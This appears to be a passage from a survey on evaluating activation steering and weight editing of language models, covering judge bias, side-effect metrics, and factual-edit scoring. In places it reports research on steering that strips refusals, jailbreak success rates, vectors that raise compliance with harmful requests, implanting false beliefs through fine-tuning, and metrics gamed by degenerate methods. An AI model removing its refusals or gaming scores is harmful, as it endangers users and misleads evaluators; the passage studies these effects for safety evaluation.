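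Now suppose another judge copies people's scores exactly, except that it adds 0.2 to every output of one method, perhaps because that method writes longer answers. If people rate the two methods equally on average, the correlation across all the outputs is still 0.99. Yet the judge would rank the favored method first even if people thought it was slightly worse, and testing more outputs wouldn't correct the ranking. Many reported leads are much smaller than 0.2, such as Jin and colleagues' lead of 0.022 over prompting on the larger AxBench model.

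The remedy is to have people rate outputs from every method and to compute, for each method, the average difference between the judge's scores and the human ratings. If that difference is the same for all methods, it doesn't affect the ranking. But this takes more ratings than most papers collect. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.7, detecting a bias of 0.2 between two methods takes about 100 rated outputs per method. A bias of 0.02 would take about 10,000, so confirming a lead that small with human ratings isn't practical.

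Agreement also depends on which outputs people rate. A random sample consists mostly of easy cases, texts that plainly do or don't show the attribute. Using a specially built test set, Pauli and colleagues found faults in similarity metrics that had not shown up on ordinary outputs. Steering researchers could likewise add texts that mention an attribute without showing it, texts with middling scores, and texts on which two judges disagree. They should report agreement on these texts separately, because a combined figure would not describe agreement on either the added texts or the random sample.

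### Targets that readers can't see

Readers' impressions are the right standard for formality or cheerfulness, because those attributes are effects on readers. But whether an answer is true doesn't depend on readers' impressions. If a steered model states that a medicine is safe to take with alcohol, ten raters may all find the answer truthful and be wrong. An automatic judge that agreed with them perfectly would measure how truthful an answer sounds, and would give higher scores to any method that made false answers more convincing.

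The better standard for truthfulness is a reference answer that somebody has checked. For honesty, the better standard is evidence of what the model knew, such as the record of past failures that Herbster and colleagues gave their judge, or the model's answers to neutral questions in *The MASK Benchmark*. People still have the narrower task of checking that the reference is right and that the scorer correctly recognizes whether an answer matches it. Raters are likely to agree much more about whether a reply discloses a security hole than about whether it is honest.

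Researchers could divide the work in a similar way when measuring flattery, which shows only when a model's answers to good and poor essays are compared. People who haven't seen the essays could rate how much praise each answer contains, and the researcher could then calculate how much the praise depends on the essay's quality. A model that praises good and poor essays equally is either flattering the weaker writers or unable to tell the essays apart. Asking it to compare a good essay with a poor one, neither written by the user, would help separate these explanations.

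An automatic score can be checked without human ratings when it is already known which texts people wrote. Jeong and colleagues took nearly 1,000 real conversations, hid the user's last message and had GPT-5 write a substitute. Their judge scored the real message as more like a user's in 63.2% of pairs and the substitute in 11.8%, with ties in the rest. The judge can therefore tell real messages from imitations on average, but a steered message with a higher score isn't necessarily more realistic, because a request could also score well by being unusually short.

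Some targets need more than one test. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) adapts six tests from research on human emotion. In some, the steered model writes freely and GPT-4o labels the emotion in the text. In others, the steered model chooses its current emotion from a list, completes word fragments or recalls words from a mixed list.

Two vectors for Llama 3.1 8B did about equally well in free writing. GPT-4o found the intended emotion in 72.7% and 74.5% of the texts, and fluency was 4.5 and 4.3 out of 5. But when the model had to choose its emotion from a list, it picked the intended one 1.7% of the time with one vector and 98.6% with the other. The two vectors came from different data and acted on different layers, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused the difference.

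Readers who saw only the free writing would probably have rated these two vectors about the same. Those ratings would be right if the aim was to produce a tone of voice. But adding readers wouldn't help test whether steering produces a consistent emotional state, because the evidence against that claim isn't in the free writing.

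## What else in the model's behavior has changed?

Style transfer research offers little help in measuring side effects on other tasks. A style transfer system only rewrites text, so researchers could judge it by reading its rewrites. They had no reason to test whether a system that turned complaints about a steak into praise had become worse at arithmetic, because it had never done arithmetic. A steering vector acts on every answer a language model gives, so researchers also have to test the model on tasks unrelated to the target behavior.

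*Evaluating Feature Steering* (2024), an Anthropic study of social bias, reported an early case in which steering one concept could also change others. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), by Sprejer and colleagues, described a trade-off between the wanted behavior and the model's general capabilities. Broader studies followed in 2026.

### Eleven kinds of damage

The widest comparison of methods is SteerScope, the test suite that *Does Steering Break Your Model?* introduced in October 2026. It has 15 metrics. One is the target score, three concern other languages and the training data, and the remaining eleven measure side effects:

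| Area | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Language | Fluency |
| Tasks | Relevance to the instruction, general knowledge, language understanding, easy math problems, obedience to exact formatting instructions |
| Safety and reliability | Harmful requests answered, harmless requests refused, social bias (two scores), choosing true statements over common misconceptions |

The researchers ran 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning as baselines, on the two-billion and nine-billion parameter versions of Gemma 2. They used 500 concepts for the tests that needed few resources and 50 for those that needed many. They ran most of the adjustable methods at 14 strengths.

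For a metric on which higher is better, the side effect at strength α is

d = (score without steering − score at α) / (range of the metric)

and for a metric on which lower is better, the subtraction runs the other way. If fluency falls from 1.9 to 1.5 on its scale from 0 to 2, d is 0.2. If the share of harmful requests that the model answers rises from 5% to 15%, d is 0.1. The composite side effect is the plain average of the eleven values.

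On both models, no activation steering method reached a higher target score than prompting without also having a larger composite side effect. Several methods did express the concept more strongly than the prompted model, and a user who needs a very strong effect may accept the larger side effect.

Heyman and Vandeputte's method, applied at every layer, raised the target score by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, and beat prompting on AxBench's combined score. Its composite side effects were 0.11 and 0.12, respectively. In a separate test with 50 concepts, the same settings lowered the larger model's relevance by 0.20 points and its fluency by 0.10, both scored out of 2. If those losses are typical, they account for only about a tenth of the composite on the larger model and less than a quarter on the smaller one. Most of the damage would then be outside what AxBench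 measures.

Some weakly steered models improved at tasks the steering did not target. On the smaller Gemma, several steering vectors raised accuracy on general knowledge questions. Reversing the vectors eliminated these gains or turned them into losses. If any small disturbance helped, both directions would have raised accuracy, so the gains probably come from some link between the steered concept and the skill.

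### A vector from shuffled labels

SteerScope also has a control that other studies could easily copy. It splits the training examples at random, instead of by whether they contain the concept, and then computes a difference of means as usual. The resulting vector comes from the same texts but has no information about the concept.

On the larger model, this vector raised AxBench's combined score by 0.027. In the same test, spherical steering, which rotates activations instead of adding to them, raised it by 0.022, and AUSteer, which adjusts selected components, lowered it by 0.012. Neither of these two methods did better than shuffled labels on these concepts, though both might on other targets.

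The control is less convincing as evidence about side effects. The shuffled vector lowered the larger model's relevance score by 0.016 points, compared with 0.379 for the real difference of means, which suggests that the damage comes from the concept rather than from changing the activations at all. But the researchers used the strength with the best combined score for each method, and for a vector with no target effect, that favors a strength that does little harm. Two random halves of a dataset also have nearly the same mean, so the vector between them is short. A better control for side effects would move the activations as far as the real vector does.

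### The same vector in another language

To test whether the effects hold on unfamiliar prompts, the researchers gave the models the same 20 instructions per concept in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows how much scores, which are out of 2, changed from those of the unsteered smaller model in the same language. "Other" is the average of the four other languages.

| Method | Target gain, English | Target gain, other | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other | Fluency lost, English | Fluency lost, other |
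|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte, all layers | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Jin and colleagues | 1.06 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

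Outside English, most methods kept their effect on the target but reduced relevance and fluency more. The exception on the target was Jin and colleagues' method, which kept less than half of its English effect. The difference of means expressed the concept as strongly as in English, but relevance and fluency fell by more than twice as much. Of the 13 methods in the paper's main comparison, 11 lost more relevance outside English and 9 lost more fluency. A researcher who checked only the target score in Korean would usually conclude that the vector worked there too.

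SteerScope's two remaining metrics measure how much a result depends on the training data. With 24 labeled examples per concept, the difference of means raised the smaller model's combined score by 0.027 on average, but the gain had a standard deviation of 0.039 across different draws of examples. Side effects measured with one draw may therefore not hold for another.

### Averaging and squaring

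SteerScope's composite lets improvements cancel damage. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, use a measure that prevents this. They call unintended changes entanglement, a problem that fine-tuning also causes, and compute it as

entanglement = √( (1/n) Σ (y′ − y)² )

where y and y′ are the scores without and with steering on each of n datasets outside the target. The invented figures below, in percentage points, show how much the choice matters.

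| | Math | Bias | Refusal | Flattery | Average damage | Entanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 20 better | 20 worse | No change | No change | 0 | 14.1 |
| Method B | 5 worse | 5 worse | 5 worse | 5 worse | 5 | 5 |

Method A looks harmless on average damage, but its entanglement is nearly three times as bad as Method B's. Squaring the changes makes large ones visible even when the average is small, but it also counts a 20-point improvement as a loss.

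Siu and colleagues tested five steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They steered the models to stop refusing harmful requests, to make fewer things up, or to show less bias, and measured the results on 18 datasets. To recover the direction of the changes, they then split the squared total into harmful and beneficial parts:

entanglement² = harm² + benefit²

Of the 990 changes the split covers, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. The harmful ones made up 52% of the count but 84.3% of the squared total. If every change carries equal weight, a typical harmful change was about 1.9 times as large as a typical beneficial one.

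These rows show some of the larger effects, again in percentage points:

| Steered to | Effect on | Entanglement | Harm | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop refusing | Social behaviors | 12.9 | 12.9 | 1.5 |
| Stop refusing | Moral judgment | 9.7 | 9.3 | 2.7 |
| Stop refusing | Honesty and factuality | 6.6 | 3.6 | 5.5 |
| Make less up | Moral judgment | 6.9 | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| Make less up | Social behaviors | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
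| Show less bias | Social behaviors | 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.1 |

Social behaviors here include flattery, favoring particular brands, posing as human and trying to prolong the conversation. Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2 points in every case.

The worst rows come from removing refusals, which is a way to attack a model and not something most users of steering want. Based on the paper's full table, that intervention accounts for about 72% of the squared total, but harmful changes still make up about 78% of the total without it.

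Another drawback of squaring is that random changes can't cancel out either. Each social behavior has only about 110 test prompts. If a slight disturbance flipped the judge's verdict on one prompt in ten, with either direction equally likely, entanglement would be about 3 points without any systematic change. Random flips could therefore explain the 3.7 and 4.2 in the table, but the 12.9 is far too large. Siu and colleagues also test individual changes for statistical significance, and those tests are a safer basis for claims about the smaller effects.

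They also reduced the damage in two ways. Their standard procedure rejects any combination of layer and strength that noticeably alters the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled when they steered refusal or hallucination. The second method, conditional steering, applies the vector only to prompts similar to those it is meant for. For refusal, it had nearly the full effect of unfiltered steering, with about as little entanglement as filtered steering. It worked badly for bias because the bias questions were too similar to ordinary prompts, so the method applied the vector when it shouldn't have.

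### A map of 67 behaviors

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (August 2026), Ong, Sim and colleagues measured how steering each of 67 behaviors affects the others. The behaviors include conciseness, empathy, giving examples and detecting harmful intent. The researchers steered two Gemma 3 models and Qwen 2.5 7B with difference-of-means vectors.

Not every vector changed its own behavior reliably. The researchers kept the 47 to 52 per model that did, and for each of them they:

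1. generated four answers at each of five strengths for 96 prompts, from "Book me a flight" to borderline harmful requests;
2. had a judge model score every answer on all 67 behaviors, mostly from 1 to 4;
3. fitted a straight line for each prompt and behavior, with the steering strength on one axis and the score on the other;
4. averaged the 96 slopes to get the effect of one behavior on another.

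This took about 128,000 answers per model. To separate effects from noise, they divided each average slope by its standard error:

t = M / (σ / √96)

M is the mean and σ is the standard deviation of the slopes across prompts. The t value is larger when an effect appears on most prompts than when it comes from a few unusual ones.

The smallest model alone required 3,432 of these tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about 170 would be positive by chance even if steering had no side effects. Ong and colleagues therefore used a correction that keeps the expected share of false positives among the reported effects below 5%. They treat effects that fail the test as zero, which is convenient for a map but doesn't show that those effects are absent. The design could miss changes smaller than about 0.1 points.

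Between 33% and 50% of the pairs passed, depending on the model, so steering one behavior typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale. Random directions, tested as a check at 7.5 times the normal strength, changed scores by only about 0.007 points.

A single pattern explains about 64% of the variation in the map. Steering tends to make answers either more elaborate, with more initiative, explanation and examples, or more terse. In unsteered text, the strongest pattern explains only about a tenth of the variation, so similar scoring of related behaviors by the judge doesn't fully explain the pattern under steering.

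Steering toward one trait often affects a second trait differently than steering toward the second affects the first. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. On the smallest model, steering toward thoroughness made the answers admit uncertainty more often, but steering toward admitting uncertainty made them less thorough. A common shortcut estimates side effects from the cosine between two steering vectors, which can't predict these differences because it is the same in both directions. The shortcut explained at most 19% of the variation, and its best variant explained 23%.

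### Predicting side effects before steering

Ong and colleagues built a better predictor that needs only unsteered text. One part is a linear map W that estimates how activations at the steering layer carry through to a later layer. The other is a probe r for each behavior, which estimates from the later activations how strongly the text shows it. The predicted effect of steering vector v on that behavior is

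r · (Wv)

In words, the predictor sends the push through the map and checks whether it arrives looking like more of the behavior or less.

For vectors not used to fit the predictor, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.35 to 0.39. That is far below the estimated 0.83 to 0.91 that a perfect predictor would reach, given the noise in the measured effects. The predictor was better at distinguishing increases from decreases. Among the strongest tenth of its predictions, it got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction.

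The predictor is less useful for finding the largest side effects. Some behaviors change no matter what the researcher steers, and ranking behaviors by their average sensitivity worked better. When a full map is already available, copying the measured effects of the most similar vector also beat the predictor, with correlations of 0.47 to 0.52. The predictor can suggest which tests to run first, but it can't replace them, because at least one in five of its strongest predictions got the direction of the change wrong.

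These results all depend on the judge's scores. A second judge model's scores agreed closely with them (a rank correlation of 0.93). But when one of the researchers rated answers for 15 prominent behaviors without seeing the judge's scores, the two sets of ratings reached the required correlation of 0.70 on only four behaviors. The map is therefore better evidence about patterns in the judge's scores than about how readers would describe the answers.

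### Removing the safety cost

If a side effect comes from one part of a steering vector, a researcher may be able to remove that part and keep the rest. Li and Kasneci (2026) tried this in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* with vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness, which also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

They look for a direction r, of length 1, and subtract the vector's component along it:

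v* = v − (r · v) r

An optimizer chooses r so that the model steered with v* refuses harmful requests at least as readily as the unsteered model. The chosen r must also leave the target behavior in the answers much as it was and not increase refusals of harmless requests.

The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over the three behaviors and seven scenarios. One scenario uses the plain request, and the other six use jailbreaks, techniques for getting around a model's refusals.

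| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original vector | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Without the known refusal direction | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Without the learned direction | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

Removing the learned direction brought the success rate close to the unsteered level or below it, and it also helped against three kinds of attack not used in training. On average, the corrected vectors produced 105%, 88% and 113% of the original change in behavior, in the table's order. The weakest result was about 75%, for positive steering on the 14B model.

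The constraints were essential. In one test on Llama, Li and Kasneci dropped both and optimized for safety alone. Harmful requests almost never succeeded, but refusals of harmless ones rose by 50 percentage points and the behavior score fell by more than 4 points out of 10. Like the program that never rewrites, a model that refuses nearly everything gets an excellent score by not doing the task. The method has no constraint for anything else, such as flattery or arithmetic, so those would need their own tests.

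Li and Kasneci cite earlier work in which a steering vector's cosine with the refusal direction, the vector that makes a model refuse when added to its activations, predicted the loss of safety. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between that cosine and the measured effect on refusal. Both results could hold, because Ong and colleagues scored ordinary answers to six sets of prompts while the earlier work used jailbreaks, and a model can become easier to jailbreak while refusing as often as before in ordinary use. The table also suggests that a steering vector with a low cosine still needs safety tests. Removing the refusal direction barely helped on two of the three models, so most of the damage there must come from somewhere else.

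### Choices that no metric settles

Someone still has to decide which behaviors to test. Social behaviors suffered most in Siu and colleagues' study, but none of SteerScope's eleven side-effect metrics covers them, so a method that made models much more flattering could still have a low composite score on SteerScope. A longer list helps, but its items can overlap. If steering makes answers more elaborate, a list that includes thoroughness, initiative and giving examples will count that one change three times. The 67 behaviors in Ong and colleagues' map amount to only about five independent patterns of change, so the number of affected behaviors depends as much on the list as on the vector.

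The weights are also a choice. An equal average treats a ten-percentage-point rise in the share of harmful requests answered the same as a ten-point fall in math. That might suit a company that makes a homework tool for adults, but hardly one whose chatbot is open to the public. SteerScope tested how much its main result depends on the weights by drawing a million random sets of them. When all sets were equally likely, in 99.8% of draws for the smaller model and 99.9% for the larger, no method beat prompting on both target score and side effects. Those figures fell to 88.6% and 92.1% when the draws favored sets that put nearly all the weight on a few metrics. The result is robust for users with broad concerns, but someone who cares about only one or two kinds of damage should look at those metrics directly.

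The hardest part is deciding whether a change is a fault or part of the target. Nobody would call it damage if a model steered to be concise gave fewer examples, but most people would if it also stopped mentioning drug interactions. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political views to the left and Llama's to the right. Siu and colleagues left political views out of the split between harm and benefit because neither direction is plainly better, but an unrequested shift in either direction is still a side effect.

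One practical test, inferred from these studies, is to reach the same target another way and check whether the side effect remains. Li and Kasneci's corrected vectors made models about as corrigible as the original vectors did, but without the extra compliance with harmful requests. This compliance therefore wasn't part of being corrigible. Two of Siu and colleagues' methods made Llama invent fewer facts when answering from memory, but one also made it more faithful to a text in the prompt and the other made it less faithful. The loss of faithfulness therefore came from the vector, not from the requested change.

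The test can show that the target doesn't imply a change, but not that it does. If every known method produces the same change, the target may imply it, or the methods may all draw on the same association in the model. Comparing them with a prompted model helps but doesn't settle the question, since the prompted model can share that association. Whoever requests the targeted change therefore has to say which other changes they would accept, preferably before seeing the scores.

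## Do the same problems arise when the weights are changed?

Most research on weight editing concerns single facts. When a company appoints a new chief executive, for example, its chatbot should give the new name without being retrained or forgetting anything else. Facts are easier to score than formality or flattery, because each has a right answer. Editing researchers still ran into most of the problems that style transfer researchers had, as well as a new one: changing one fact often makes other facts wrong.

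### How researchers score an edited fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, set out scores that many later papers use or adapt. Their own editing method, ROME, treats a weight matrix W in a middle layer as a lookup table. When the model reads a subject's name, the layer computes a vector k, the key, and Wk carries what the layer has stored about that subject. The researcher finds a vector v that would lead the model to the new answer, then changes the matrix so that the key k returns v:

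W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Here Λ is proportional to v − Wk, the gap between the desired value and the current one. C summarizes the keys in a sample of Wikipedia text, which helps limit damage to other facts. For any other key q, the output changes by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k)ᵀq, so the edit can also change outputs for subjects with similar keys.

Their test set, CounterFact, consists of false statements, so that a model is unlikely to have learned them in training. In one example, they edit GPT-2 XL to generate text in which Pierre Curie, a physicist, works in medicine. The table uses this edit to illustrate the scores. The last column is an inference.

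| Score | Test on the Curie edit | Closest style transfer score |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | After "Pierre Curie's area of work is", "medicine" is likelier than "physics" | Target score |
| Paraphrase | The same holds after "Pierre Curie's expertise is in the field of" | Target score on new wording |
| Neighborhood | For Robert Millikan, another physicist, "physics" is still likelier than "medicine" | Content preservation |
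| Consistency | Free text about Curie shares vocabulary with texts about people in medicine | Target score on free text |
| Fluency | Free text about Curie doesn't keep repeating the same two or three words | Fluency |

Efficacy demands little. An edit passes if "medicine" has a probability of 2% and "physics" 1%, even if the model would actually write "chemistry".

The printed outputs include several kinds of failure. After an edit with an older method called KE, the model wrote "medicine medicine medicine" and also said that Millikan worked in medicine. After an edit with ROME, the model wrote that Curie worked with "the physician Joseph Lister", and it still said that Millikan worked in astronomy, an error the unedited model had also made.

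Meng and colleagues also had 15 volunteers compare ROME with a constrained form of fine-tuning. The volunteers found ROME's text somewhat less fluent, although the two methods had almost the same fluency score (621.9 and 621.4). The score measures the variety of word sequences, so it detects repetition but misses other faults. Simple counts have the same limitation when used to evaluate steered text.

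### A coin flip with a good score

CounterFact's overall score is the harmonic mean of efficacy, paraphrase and neighborhood. Meng and colleagues average each of the three over the test set before combining them, a flaw Krishna and colleagues had exposed in style transfer evaluation two years earlier. As in style transfer, this flaw can inflate the score of a useless method. Suppose a program flips a coin for each requested edit and either fine-tunes the model heavily or does nothing. The coin-flip row below is calculated from the published rows for GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model.

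| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 23.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 25.5 |
| Coin flip between the two | 58.2 | 57.6 | 46.7 | 53.6 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |

The coin flip more than doubles the score of either method without improving any edit. If the researcher combined the three scores for each edit before averaging, the coin flip could score at most about 24.6. ROME's lead is far too large to come from this flaw, but the flaw could distort a comparison of weaker methods.

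*KLOD* (2026) uses a plain average of four measures, which is even easier to exploit because a high value on one can make up for a zero on another. The paper calls this average a descriptive summary and doesn't use it to tune the method.

### Answers the model has to write itself

By 2025, many papers on model editing reported success rates of about 96%. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods on three models, using questions the models had answered wrongly, and scored the edited models as in ordinary question answering. The average success rate on Llama 2 7B Chat was 38.5%.

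The drop came mainly from the change in scoring, not from harder questions. When only the scoring changed, the average across methods and models fell from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact and from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE, an older set of factual questions.

Much of the earlier scoring relied on teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token after being given the correct preceding ones, whatever it predicted itself. Suppose the new answer to "To whom was Grete Stern married?" is "Horacio Coppola". A model that would have begun with "Walter" still gets credit for following "Horacio" with "Coppola". The method also cuts off the model's answer at the length of the correct one.

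Yang and colleagues changed the scoring one part at a time, using Llama 3 8B and 3,000 questions. Their success rates are arranged below so that each row keeps the changes above it. WISE stores its edits in an added memory module.

| Scoring | Fine-tuning | ROME | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier practice | 100.0% | 98.5% | 90.8% |
| With task instructions before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 83.8% |
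| The model continues from its own words | 80.0% | 85.1% | 59.2% |
| An LLM judge replaces token matching | 75.1% | 78.3% | 48.2% |
| The model's answer runs to its natural end | 52.8% | 55.6% | 10.8% |

The largest drop in every column comes from letting the model finish its answer. One edited model correctly answered "April 1st" and then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". Another kept repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". The repetition is a failure of fluency rather than of the edit. A single success rate combines these two faults, which style transfer researchers score separately. Some models may also have rambled before the edit.

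An unedited model can score surprisingly well under teacher forcing. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an unedited Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 45.7% under teacher forcing and 18.1% when it wrote its own answers. AlphaEdit, a recent method related to ROME, scored 96.2% and 78.0% on the same two measures. A reader who saw only the 96.2% would credit the edit with nearly twice its actual gain of 50.5 points.

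Practice has only partly changed. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) and *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) avoid relying on teacher forcing, but *KLOD* still uses it.

Repeated edits add a difficulty that steering has to a lesser degree, because each edit stays in the weights when the next is made. Yang and colleagues found that ROME's success rate had fallen to 0.1% after 1,000 consecutive edits to Llama 2. GRACE, which keeps its edits in a separate module, left unrelated answers unchanged but succeeded on only 1.5% of the edits. Its perfect preservation score is about as uninformative as that of a style transfer system that copies its input.

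### Producing an answer and accepting it

A model can learn to produce a new answer whenever it reads a name, without treating the new fact as true. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with negation. One edit changes the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model should continue "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but it shouldn't give that answer after "is not".

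The researchers made 2,000 edits per dataset with nine methods. After edits with MEMIT, which extends ROME to several layers, Llama 3 gave the new answer to 98.2% of the positive CounterFact prompts and 69.4% of the negated ones. When they negated the edit itself, for example to teach the model that a language is not English, it still gave the answer that the edit negated ("English" in this example) to 81.5% of the positive prompts.

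Liu and colleagues suspect that the edit ties the new word to the name, largely regardless of the words in between. This is plausible because the key in ROME's formula comes from the subject's name. But the results vary more than the paper's conclusion suggests. On another dataset, Wiki-Counterfact, the same model gave the new answer to only 6.2% of the negated prompts. The results also don't include the unedited model, which might continue "is not" with "French" too.

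In their other test, which has no negation, they asked edited models whether the new statement was true or false. After MEMIT edits on CounterFact, Qwen 2.5 produced the new answer in 93.4% of cases but judged the new statement true in 37.3%.

Gu and colleagues had edited models choose between the old answer, the new one and "uncertain". Models that had given the new answer when writing freely often chose the old one here. Steering, by contrast, tended to look more successful in multiple choice than in open answers. Both findings make sense if a method does best in the format of its training examples, since Pres and colleagues' steering vector came from multiple-choice examples, while these editing methods train on direct answers. A test in a different format from the training examples is therefore more informative for both.

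### Damage that appears when the subject comes up

In CounterFact's neighborhood test, the question about Millikan doesn't mention Curie. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) made the test harder by putting the edited statement before the question. In the Darrieux case, the prompt becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is", and the right answer is still French.

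The table gives the share of prompts on which the correct answer was likelier than the edited one.

| Method | GPT-2 XL, standard | GPT-2 XL, harder | GPT-J, standard | GPT-J, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| ROME | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| MEMIT | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

The unedited models also do worse on the harder test, probably because they tend to repeat a word they have just read, so editing accounts for only part of the drop. On GPT-2 XL, ROME is 0.02 below the unedited model on the standard test and 0.38 below it on the harder one. Constrained fine-tuning ranks worst on the standard test and best on the harder one, but it is much worse than ROME at carrying the new fact over to paraphrases.

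As Pauli and colleagues later found in style transfer, the ordinary test material had hidden the fault.

Comparing only two words also hides damage. After an edit that moved the Louvre to Rome, mentioning the museum made words such as "Vatican" more likely as well. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore also measure the change in the whole next-token distribution:

KL = Σ P(w) × log(P(w) / P′(w))

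P and P′ are the probabilities of token w before and after the edit, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The value is zero if the probabilities didn't change. On the harder test, constrained fine-tuning does better by this measure too on GPT-J, but MEMIT stays slightly ahead on GPT-2 XL.

*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that all preservation tests should use the unedited model as the reference. Many papers instead compare the edited model with a fixed correct answer. In a sample of 2,000 ZsRE questions used this way, the fixed answer matched the unedited Llama 3's own answer only about 33% of the time. Under teacher forcing, the unedited model scored 40.6% on the questions where the answers matched and 37.6% on the others, so the score hardly depended on whether the model knew the fact. Teacher forcing supplies the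 earlier tokens of the correct answer, and a model given "Hugo" can guess "Weaving" without knowing anything about the film.

### Changes that an edit requires

The unedited model is the wrong reference for some questions. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of Lionel Messi's move from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami. The table extends this example.

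| Question | Before the edit | After the edit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which team does Messi play for? | Paris Saint-Germain | Inter Miami | The edit itself |
| In which league? | The French league | The North American league | Must change |
| Where does he live? | France | The United States | Very likely changes |
| Where was he born? | Argentina | Argentina | Must stay |
| Does he enjoy his new city? | No such city yet | Unknown | The edit doesn't settle it |

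If an edit changes a model's answer about a player's club to Inter Miami and leaves every other answer alone, it has no side effects, but the model still places the player in the French league. Content preservation, as style transfer researchers use it, allows the changes that a request implies but gives no credit for making them. This rarely matters in a short rewrite, where the target score covers most of the implied changes. For example, a review rewritten to be positive would lose points on that score if it still contained "it was too dry". An edited fact also affects the answers to other questions, so those answers need a score of their own.

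Cohen and colleagues wrote logical rules for 54 relations and used them to generate several kinds of test. For example, if an edit gives Prince a new brother, the model must also treat Prince as that brother's sibling, give a new answer to "Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records?", and keep Prince's mother and other siblings the same. The researchers kept only edits that had worked and questions that the model could answer before the edit.

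Average accuracy for the editing methods was still only 38% to 66%. Models carried the edit over to another name for the same person with at least 86.8% accuracy. Accuracy on the edit's logical consequences was much lower. After ROME edits to GPT-J, it was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, about whom the model has more facts to update. *ChainEdit* (2025), which uses logical rules to spread an edit, also treats these consequences as the hardest category.

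When ROME failed on LLaMA, the model gave the old answer in only 20.5% of the cases examined. In 45% it avoided answering, with text such as "unknown", and in 34.5% it gave a wrong or unrelated answer. A metric that checked only whether the answer had changed would count many of these failures as successful updates.

Putting "Imagine that" before the new fact in the prompt worked better than editing the weights. On LLaMA, it scored 29 points higher than ROME. This comparison resembles the one between steering and prompting, but a prompted model can use a fact without treating it as true.

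Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested that difference on Llama 3.3 70B. One of their false facts is that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Without mentioning the fact, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told the model that it might have learned something false, and had another model argue with it.

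Models given the false facts in a prompt used them in tasks but often gave them up when challenged. AlphaEdit did poorly on both kinds of test, though Slocum and colleagues had to break each detailed story into single sentences for it, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Models fine-tuned on about 40,000 generated documents per fact usually passed both, except when the fact contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text.

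This study also suggests a way to decide which consequences an edit requires. No rule can determine from the edited sentence alone whether a year would still have the same length if gravity followed a different law. Slocum and colleagues wrote several paragraphs about a world in which the fact is true, including its implications, so the request specified more of the answers.

### A side effect that appears only after later training

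Fine-tuning can also change a model's general behavior, and here the consequences are even harder to list. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, cite earlier findings that training a model to be warmer can make it more sycophantic, and that training it to write insecure code can make it misbehave on unrelated prompts. To study how such links arise, they created some deliberately:

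1. They fine-tuned a model on 1,000 generated documents about an invented character with two unrelated-looking behaviors, mixed with ordinary web text.
2. They fine-tuned it again on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the behaviors, the targeted one.
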